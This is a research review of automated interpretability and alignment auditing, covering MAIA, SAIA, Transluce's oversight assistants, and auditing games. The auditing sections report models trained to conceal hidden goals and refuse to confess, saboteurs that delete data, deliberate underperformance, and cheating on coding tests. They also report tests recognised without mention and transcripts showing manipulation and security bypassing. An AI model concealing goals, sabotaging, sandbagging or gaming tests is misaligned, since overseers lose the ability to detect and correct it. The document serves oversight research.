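MAIA's best result came from a task in which its descriptions had to be useful. The researchers trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background. The test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that had learned to recognize snow instead of a breed would fail. ResNet-18's accuracy on the test pictures was 73.1%.

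The researchers picked the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the last layer. MAIA then tested each one on different breeds and backgrounds and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed wherever the dog was. A simple classifier trained on those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for 22 neurons chosen at random and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. A classifier tuned on pictures with balanced backgrounds did about equally well (83.0%), although MAIA had seen no such pictures.

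GPT-4V also labelled the same 50 neurons from their top images alone. A classifier that used the neurons it had labelled as dogs reached only 69.0%. MAIA used the same backbone, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of experiments than the comparisons with MILAN. It still doesn't isolate the effect of experiments, because MAIA's instructions explained what a spurious neuron was, while the one-shot version only wrote captions that the researchers then sorted.

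MAIA also searched for biases in ResNet-152 by looking for settings in which the model gave a lower score to an object that was plainly there. It found some broad patterns, but there was no ground truth to check them against.

### Where MAIA went wrong

The image tools often failed. The editor might remove the wrong object or change half of the picture, so the researchers instructed MAIA to replace objects instead of removing them. Using a better image generator, DALL-E 3, raised scores on ResNet-152 and CLIP but not on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the tools limited MAIA more than its ability to use them did.

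MAIA's confirmation bias is harder to attribute to its tools. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any image in the dataset, then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that picture. The instruction to update its hypotheses only when an activation was higher than before may have encouraged this, since a low activation is often what refutes a hypothesis.

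MAIA had more basic problems when it ran on weaker underlying models. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, it once reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that people still have to supervise MAIA, and that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that the problem is absent.

This is decent evidence that AI can do the work at the scale of a single neuron in a vision model with tens of millions of parameters. People still chose the neurons, supplied the tools and decided what an answer should look like. MAIA changed images but never activations, so it could find out what a neuron responds to but not how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output, except indirectly in the dog experiment. It also never had to explain how several neurons work together, and agents took on circuits in language models only later. It is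 also unclear whether the method would have been affordable for a whole model, since MAIA described only 300 real neurons, while OpenAI's explain-and-simulate pipeline had covered 307,200.

### A successor that tests its conclusions

*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA, in a compact version limited to 25 rounds, to label visual concepts. Some of MAIA's developers made a more substantial change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, an agent that must test its conclusion before it can stop.

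SAIA first investigates much as MAIA does. When it reaches a conclusion, such as that a model recognises teddy bears more readily in educational settings, a separate language model writes prompts for pictures of teddy bears with and without that setting. If the subject model's scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts another round. In this example, it found that the high scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, and changed its hypothesis. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

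To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 simulated object detectors with 18 kinds of bias. One gave a bird its full score only when it was on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the detectors' scores better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and backbone, and better than the best of ten such agents working independently. This measure gives SAIA an advantage, because SAIA runs nearly the same test on itself. When GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true answers, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, even for detectors with a strong bias.

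SAIA also found biases in widely used models. CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, a model for detecting objects, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings are about behaviour, because SAIA has access only to the images and the model's scores. Barez and colleagues accept that such an agent does not explain internal mechanisms, but argue that its explanations can still be valuable if they predict what the model does on new inputs.

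SAIA did worse on detectors with unusual biases, such as one that responded to aprons only when men wore them. Li and colleagues suspect that the backbone model's own assumptions narrowed the hypotheses it considered. They also built ten detectors with two biases each. Five responded only when both attributes were present, as with a bench that was wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of these. The other five responded to either attribute, and SAIA found both in only one of them, probably because it stopped once it had one explanation that worked. The MAIA-style agent did not find both in any of the ten.

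## 2024 to early 2026: Transluce's case for training AI systems to oversee AI systems

FIND, MAIA and SAIA all ran on general-purpose models that nobody had trained to study other models. Atkinson and Feucht note that Sarah Schwettmann led the work on MAIA at MIT with Tamar Rott Shaham. In October 2024, Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Transluce, a nonprofit that trains models to study other models.

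Transluce argued in its founding letter that AI companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because their commercial interests conflict with that role. It wanted the tools for inspecting models to be open so that outsiders could test and improve them. It planned to start with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and later work with governments and the leading AI developers.

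One limit of this plan is that a tool that reads neurons needs the model's weights, so outsiders can study only the behaviour of a closed model such as GPT-4o. A commenter on the letter objected that people will learn to game any public test. An evaluator who keeps the test private and offers it as a service at least knows how many times a developer has tried to pass.

Transluce's independence is also a matter of degree. In a fundraising statement from the end of 2025, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and put earned revenue at about 20% of its funding. It listed Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the users of its main product, but did not break the revenue down by customer.

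### The argument for specialised overseers

Steinhardt made the full argument in January 2026 in *Oversight Assistants*, a Transluce report. People currently do most oversight. They rate a model's outputs during training and test it afterwards, perhaps with a chatbot's help. As AI systems get smarter, people find it harder to detect the systems' errors. Steinhardt thinks general chatbots will not solve this, because they will become superhuman overseers only when AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. Their abilities are also uneven, so on some tasks an AI system will be better at doing the work than at helping a person check it.

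He proposes instead to train AI systems specifically for oversight. AI has improved fastest in areas with plentiful training data, such as code and mathematics, and models produce enormous amounts of data about themselves. A single collection of transcripts, the records of what AI agents did and wrote, can contain 400 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about ten working years to read it.

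Training also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Steinhardt argues that most oversight tasks are hard to solve but easy to verify. For example, finding a situation in which a coding assistant puts malware into a user's program may take a long search, but checking such a case once it is found is much easier. If a program can do the checking, its results can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores.

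If this works, a group could oversee frontier models without building one. Steinhardt hopes many organisations will then do this work, free of the developers' conflict of interest.

To show how widely the argument applies, he sorts oversight tasks by the question and by the source of data. The examples in this table paraphrase his:

| Data source | What happened? | What could have happened? | Why did it happen? |
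|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | Search transcripts for signs of flattery | Find prompts that lead to harmful advice | Change part of a prompt and see whether the answer changes |
| Representations | Describe what activates a neuron | Find a text that activates a given feature | Trace which components produced an answer |
| Training data | Find texts about biosecurity in the training set | Find a fine-tuning set that would cause a given behaviour | Work out which training texts caused a behaviour |

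Steinhardt expects progress on one task to help with the others. For example, neuron descriptions make it easier to trace an answer to its causes, and each strange behaviour a search finds is another case to explain. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026) went further and proposed a single training objective for such questions.

### An explainer trained on the best of many guesses

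Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had already tried this on the task of describing neurons. Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Its neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so each one needed two descriptions. The procedure was:

1. The researchers ran chat logs and web text through the subject model and kept the excerpts on which each neuron's activation was most extreme.
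2. GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, received 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the most active tokens marked. It wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons.
3. A simulator, which was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, used each description to predict the neuron's activations on 25 other excerpts. Of these, 20 had extreme activations and 5 were random. The score was a correlation, as in OpenAI's method.
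4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best description of each neuron.
5. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for each description they needed across the whole subject model, and the best ones went into a public database.
6. They fine-tuned a second Llama 8B model on the database's descriptions of 8,000 neurons. This was the final explainer.

The selection step makes a large difference. For one neuron, the candidate descriptions included "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Adding candidates always helped, but with diminishing returns. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached the same score with 50 candidates as the original did with 150.

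To compare the descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand, making about three attempts per neuron with the simulator's score as feedback. On fresh excerpts, the human descriptions scored an average of 0.55 and those of the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.61. GPT-4o-mini had an advantage because it got 25 attempts. But the researcher took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace, describing every neuron in the model being studied would take nearly 14 working years.

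The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, about a third as much, which supports the claim that checking a finding costs less than making it. However, the scoring uses only five random excerpts, so it has much the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's score. Choi and colleagues also accept that their descriptions may not cover a neuron's weaker activations, which sometimes matter for the behaviour a user wants to understand.

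### Can oversight be separated from general capability?

Steinhardt treats the final explainer as direct evidence that a specialised model can outperform a much larger one. He says the explainer, which is based on Llama 8B, outperformed GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger. Choi and colleagues reported a narrower result. They compared the explainer with GPT-4o-mini, not GPT-4, and its advantage over the fine-tuned version was small. The human comparison used the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, not the Llama explainer.

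The Llama explainer also learned from descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so it still depended on a general model made by a large developer. The experiment shows that a small model can match or slightly beat its teacher at one narrow task, given a good way to select the teacher's best answers. That is useful, but it is far from showing that oversight in general can be separated from general capability.

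Other results suggest that general capability still matters. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote higher-scoring explanations, and EleutherAI found that open models explained features somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both findings are compatible with Steinhardt's result, because special training and a better starting model may both help. If so, the developer with the best general model also has the best starting point for an overseer, and outsiders would have to make up the difference with data.

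The answer probably depends on the task. Choi and colleagues found that asking the explainer to reason step by step made its descriptions worse, perhaps because they became less varied. Describing a neuron from prepared excerpts seems to require little planning, but an interpretability agent has to choose experiments and interpret surprising results. The backbone model mattered a great deal for that work, as MAIA's errors with a weaker backbone showed.

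The experiment also provides little evidence about scale, because the explainer, the simulator and the subject model were all the same size. An 8B explainer might explain the neurons of a model a hundred times larger just as well, since its input is only text and marked tokens, but the larger model may have concepts that a small explainer lacks.

### Explanations that please the scorer

A commenter on Steinhardt's essay asked whether people had evaluated the explainer independently. The commenter argued that, with enough training, such models tend to exploit a language model that judges them by producing explanations that sound good to the judge but not to people.

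Steinhardt answered that the score depends on how well the explanation predicts real activations, which the explainer cannot change, and not on a language model's judgment of how good the explanation sounds. He conceded that an explainer could still game the score by learning to write in whatever way suits the simulator, the language model that turns explanations into predictions. He thought this was probably happening, but when he and his colleagues checked examples by hand, the higher-scoring explanations did seem better.

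One published example is a neuron that responded to text about reinforcement learning. The machine's description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three examples, and it scored 0.83. The human description was "Terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by seven examples, and it scored 0.74. Most readers would learn the same thing from both, but the 0.09 gap in their scores is larger than the machine's average lead over the human.

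Choi and colleagues repeated the human comparison with a different simulator, a Llama 70B model without any special training. The machine's lead fell from 0.06 to 0.04 (0.38 against 0.34), and the number of neurons on which it won fell from 75 to 65 out of 100. The two leads are hard to compare because scores were lower overall, but some of the original advantage may have come from the fit between explainer and simulator. The machine's descriptions still scored higher, so gaming does not explain the whole result. However, the second simulator was another language model from the same family and might share some of the first one's biases, so only tests on people would settle whether the descriptions help people.

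### Searching for rare behaviours and reading transcripts

Transluce also trained models to search for unwanted behaviour. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They trained investigator models to take a description of a behaviour and write prompts likely to cause it. The training rewarded variety as well as success, so that an investigator would not keep repeating one strategy. In one test, the investigators' prompts made the target model hallucinate 85% of the time.

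Rare behaviours are harder, because the investigator almost never receives a reward. Suppose a prompt leads to harmful advice once in 10,000 answers. An investigator that samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful advice. A better prompt might raise the rate to one in 1,000, but about nine out of ten batches of 100 answers would still contain no harmful advice, so the investigator usually could not tell that the prompt was better.

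Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, described a way round this. A second model, called the proposal model, writes answers that show the behaviour, and the investigator's reward depends on how likely the subject model would have been to give them. A bound of this kind has the general form

log P(B | x) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Here P(B | x) is the probability that prompt x leads to behaviour B. Each y is an answer from the proposal model that shows the behaviour, p is the probability that the subject model would give that answer, and q is the probability that the proposal model would. The right-hand side rises gradually as prompts improve, even while the behaviour is too rare to observe.

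With this technique, an investigator found a prompt that led a Qwen model to advise a simulated user in distress to harm themselves. Anyone with access to the model can easily confirm such a finding by running the prompt again. But Schwettmann pointed out that the method finds situations that can cause a behaviour without showing how often they arise in real use. It also doesn't explain the behaviour in terms of the model's internals, and if the search finds nothing, the behaviour may still exist.

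Docent, which Transluce announced in March 2025, examines behaviour that has already happened. A user loads a set of agent transcripts and describes a concern in ordinary words, for example that an agent is cheating on its tasks. Docent turns the description into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and the user refines it by looking at examples. This helps because people disagree about what counts as flattery, for example, and a written rubric gives them a specific definition to debate.

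Transluce reported that more than 25 organisations had used Docent, and that the tool had played a part in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before the model's release. This shows demand for Docent but doesn't establish its accuracy. Users can check the transcripts that Docent flags, but they can't easily check the ones it doesn't flag. Steinhardt proposes dealing with omissions by comparing summaries, since one that includes an important point should be preferred to one that leaves it out, but this requires a person or model to write the better summary first.

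### From descriptions to causes

Monitor, an interface that Transluce released with the neuron descriptions, lets users investigate why the subject model gave a strange answer. It shows which neurons influenced the answer, and an AI assistant groups them by their descriptions. The user can then suppress a group and see whether the answer changes.

Transluce's main example was a mistake many models make, treating 9.11 as larger than 9.8. Choi and colleagues mention that Monitor revealed "bible" neurons that were active on text without any biblical content. Chapter and verse numbers are one possible source of the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. A user who commented on Transluce's founding letter reported a similar case. Llama answered zero when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "berry". Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, probably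 because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed these neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

This is a causal intervention, so it is better evidence than a plausible description alone, but a corrected answer is still weak support for the explanation. The user did not report suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons, which might also have changed the answer. Nor did the user report trying other words to see whether the same neurons cause the same mistake.

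A year later, Transluce researchers had a more systematic method. They published a first version of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) in November 2025. In late 2025, researchers who traced circuits in fine detail mostly used SAE features or similar units, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons could work just as well with two changes.

One was to use the activations of the neurons themselves instead of the output of the MLP, in which the contributions of many neurons are already mixed. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The other was a better estimate of each neuron's influence. Take the sentence beginnings "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". The influence of a neuron is roughly

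influence = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the two texts and m is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The derivative says how much m changes when a changes slightly. The researchers calculated it on a simplified version of the model in which straight-line approximations replace the curved steps, but tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

They then held every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measured m again:

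faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none))

where m(none) is the value with all neurons held at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and the rest of the model without the circuit should score 0. On grammatical agreement of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to both. The connections were less tidy. To exceed 80% faithfulness when they also removed connections, the researchers needed about 100,000 of them.

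### Is "why" as easy to check as "what"?

The same researchers traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked by hand 23 whose descriptions, from the database of Choi and colleagues, seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the steps Anthropic had reported for a different model.

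When the researchers strengthened or weakened each group of neurons, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as their labels suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made Llama name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The "state" group failed the test. Its neurons had sensible descriptions, but steering them did not change the top answer. Perhaps the label was wrong, or other neurons served the same function and compensated for the change. In either case, an experiment that took little effort exposed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions. Steinhardt's argument relies on this kind of check.

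Passing the test proves less, because Steinhardt's standard for a "why" claim has two parts. Researchers should vary the supposed cause and check that the effect follows, and they should also list rival explanations and run experiments that tell them apart. The first part is quick, but the second requires a new search, and researchers can never be sure that their list is complete. For instance, the "Texas" neurons might represent Texas or large southern states in general. The Dallas question alone cannot separate these explanations, though a question about a city in Louisiana might.

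Answers to "what" questions about a neuron are easier to check than answers to "why" questions, because researchers can compare the predicted activations with the real ones. A yes to a "what could have happened" question is easier still to check, since one reproducible example proves it. "Why" questions have no similar test, so the claim that verification is easy is weakest for the questions where interpretability would be most useful.

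Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automated pipeline that groups and describes the neurons. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* criticizes OpenAI's work on models with few connections for aiming only for small circuits that perform well, and presents four lines of evidence that the method for shrinking these circuits produces misleading explanations. OpenAI's method differs from Transluce's, but the warning applies to any circuit judged mainly by its size and score.

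Another commenter asked Steinhardt how he would train overseers for tasks that even experts cannot verify, such as recognising cheating in code that fools expert programmers. He replied that such properties should break down into simpler concepts that people or programs can verify, and that an assistant that understood all of these concepts and how they combine could answer the harder question. Whether this works depends on understanding the combination, because someone could confirm the description of every neuron in a circuit and still misunderstand how the neurons produce the answer together.

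The same commenter worried that subject models could learn to deceive their overseers, which would make verification even harder. Steinhardt hopes a sufficiently powerful overseer can catch such deception.

### Measuring what people learn

Steinhardt proposes judging an oversight assistant by how well it helps people understand the subject model. After people use the assistant, evaluators ask them probing questions about the model and check their answers. A better assistant should lead to more accurate answers and fewer surprises. MAIA went through a small version of this test, in which people read a neuron's description and picked the images that activated it.

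Such a test would expose an explainer that had only learned to score well with a simulator, because its descriptions would not help human readers. It would also help show whether specialised training is worthwhile, if one comparison group used a general chatbot and another had no assistant.

But it is much slower than automatic scoring, so it could hardly replace the simulator during training. The open problems Steinhardt lists include training without a bottleneck of human labels and evaluating systems when human judgement is unreliable. The questions also need reliable answers. Researchers can answer questions about behaviour by running the subject model, but to answer questions about why it behaves that way, they would need either a very well-tested explanation or a model in which they had planted the cause themselves.

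## 2025 to 2026: agents that audit models with hidden faults

In an auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately trains a hidden goal or bad habit into a model, and a second group, the auditors, tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can check the auditors' findings, which nobody can do after an audit of an ordinary model.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind for four human teams in early 2025. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent University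 of Oxford paper. The paper supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits.

The teams had different kinds of access, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a digest of new research, gives their results:

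| Teams | Access | Found the hidden goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Sparse autoencoders | Yes, both |
| One | Training data and unrestricted sampling, but no SAEs | Yes |
| One | Ordinary chat access only | No |

The SAE teams quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The team without SAEs made the model begin its answers with a supposed private note about what it should not mention, and the model revealed its hidden fault when it continued the note. The game had only one or two teams for each kind of access, so it could not show how useful each tool was. It did show that auditors could win without looking at the model's internals.

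### Three agents from Anthropic

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the model's hidden fault. An agent can start from scratch each time, so researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and compare the success rates. Anthropic presented three auditing agents in July 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

The investigator agent played the same game as the human teams, using chat, search over the training data and interpretability tools. A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings in an outer loop, the success rate rose to 42%.

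That is a large gain, but smaller than one might expect. If the runs succeeded independently and the pooling step always recognised a correct answer, four runs would be enough:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 0.43

So either the investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often passed over the right answer.

The evaluation agent has an easier task. A researcher names a behaviour, such as flattery, and the agent designs, codes and runs a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel to look for problems that nobody has named. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

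Anthropic had also used the game to develop the investigator, so the investigator's success rates may not carry over to other models. The agents had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, a problem human auditors would not have, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person equally.

### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and search over the training data were key to winning. In one example, an interpretability tool led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by testing the model.

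However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents about the Oxford paper, but failed with one trained without those documents. The first SAE may have worked mostly as an indirect way of searching for incriminating text.

They repeated the game in 2026 with a newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a reward model. Agents with an activation-reading model found the root cause, even without the training data.

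Access to more data sometimes made the agents perform worse. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search everything. The agents with full access assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and spent most of their searches on data from those stages.

Some evidence on SAEs is more positive. When Anthropic researchers built an open replication of the game's model on Llama, they found that an SAE feature from the original Llama, related to reinforcement learning, was active when the model exploited the biases. They did not run an auditing game with this model, so they could not say whether the feature would have led anyone to the hidden goal.

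### AuditBench: 56 models to audit

All of this evidence comes from one kind of hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models with 14 different behaviours. Some behaviours, like constant flattery, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

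All the models in the main experiments are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and there are four for each behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in two ways:

- *Transcripts:* the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Documents:* the model trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which it had shown the behaviour.

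Many of these models confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, in two ways. The milder method trained the model on conversations from which another language model had removed the confessions. The stronger method, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples to avoid. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively.

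The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

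Several tools changed how the agent got text out of the model. *Text completion* gave the model the start of a text, without the usual chat format, and let it continue. *User sampling* had the model write the user's side of the conversation. *Prefilling* forced the model's answer to begin with chosen words. Each also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and the agent received all the results. Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing agent that expands short instructions into long test conversations.

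| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools used the model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, an activation-reading model and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent transcript-trained models they made almost no difference, and after KTO they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

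The advantage of the scaffolded tools also depended on how the researchers planted the fault. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on more than 80% of runs with document-trained models, probably because a model that learned its behaviour from documents will readily write more such documents. On models trained on transcripts and with KTO, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

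Auditors cannot always find a model's hidden faults by talking to it. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which human auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

### From an active feature to a behavioural test

One planted behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained model with the milder secrecy training, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool.

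The tool worked in several steps:

1. The researchers ran the model on 50 general questions and recorded its activations at layer 50.
2. An SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, turned the activations into features that already had labels. The tool kept the 50 most active features at each token.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features that were only about things like grammar. It also removed positions where the remaining features had no common theme.
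4. The agent received the list that was left.

For this model, the list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. These gave the agent a topic to ask about but did not identify the fault, since a model might have such features active for harmless reasons. The agent questioned the model on AI policy until it found that the model opposed regulation selectively, when it concerned AI. This conclusion rests on the model's behaviour, which anyone can check by asking the same questions, so it would hold even if the feature's label were somewhat wrong.

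SAEs were not the best tool even here. The activation-reading model led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion each led to success in 15.

### Good evidence that did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model that was told about the planted behaviour judged whether each tool output was evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

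In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it, though it was a good tool. Agents with prefilling often made the model begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded versions worked better because they did not rely on the agent to think of good inputs.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty often made models claim faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model. They noticed more often that a model gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone), but less often that a model was excessively concerned for animals (37 of 64, against 60).

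The third cause is that agents failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint in hindsight. But the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

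This qualifies Steinhardt's argument that oversight tasks are hard to solve but easy to verify. Sheshadri and colleagues agree that checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy. But an auditor first has to think of the hypothesis, and evaluating a tool with a judge who knows the answer skips that step. The gap may shrink with stronger agents, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, since Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available when they ran the experiments.

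In January, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) set out an agenda in which generating hypotheses is also central. It proposes a system that tests explicit hypotheses about a model's internals and predicts the side effects of each edit. A doctor, for example, could use it to question the model's behaviour, get an explanation in medical terms and order a correction.

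### Audits before release

Developers already use auditing agents on models they are about to release. Anthropic built its red-teaming agent for the assessment of Claude 4 in 2025. The agent found several behaviours described in the system card, the safety report published with the model. One was the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations between copies of the model drift into spiritual language. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic later ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse.

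*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how far an audit conducted through conversation can be trusted. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They added two harmless models and ran the company's usual auditing agent on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to review the results.

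The researcher identified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the agent had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. All five models misbehaved more than a normal Claude model, so the sabotage did not stand out in the averages. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have caught the saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, a check that takes little effort but still needs a person.

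During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, findings from the model's internals helped researchers explain a behaviour that conversation had already revealed. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Output from an activation-reading model suggested that Opus had inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language. This led researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

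A model's internals can also reveal things it never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, and that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had considered how its answers would be graded during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated search for training transcripts with unusually active features. The search found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In another case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The feature does not show that the model felt guilty, but it flagged a transcript worth reading.

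Researchers worked out the Russian case by reading the tool's output, and a fixed pipeline ran the search for unusual features. Neither is an example of an agent investigating a frontier model's internals on its own and finding something important.

### Are planted faults like real ones?

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues concede this about their own models, which they deliberately trained to show each behaviour using a narrow set of examples. Such training changes a small part of the model's representations that researchers can often read. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent could work out the subject of such training by comparing activations before and after. A fault that develops gradually, from millions of varied examples, might not leave such a clear trace.

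Anthropic's researchers justify using the model from the original game by arguing that exploiting a reward model is a known problem in frontier models. This is a good reason to study that fault, but it is little evidence about whether a model stores a planted version the same way as a natural one. How the fault is stored seems to matter, because the SAE worked only when it had been trained on the invented documents.

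Sheshadri and colleagues give a more cautious answer. They recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way of planting a fault best imitates the difficulty of auditing a future model. In their own results, access to internals helped on the document-trained models with mild secrecy training but hurt on the KTO models, so testing only one of these kinds would have been misleading. Still, all four kinds of model come from narrow training, so variety among them does not fully answer the objection.

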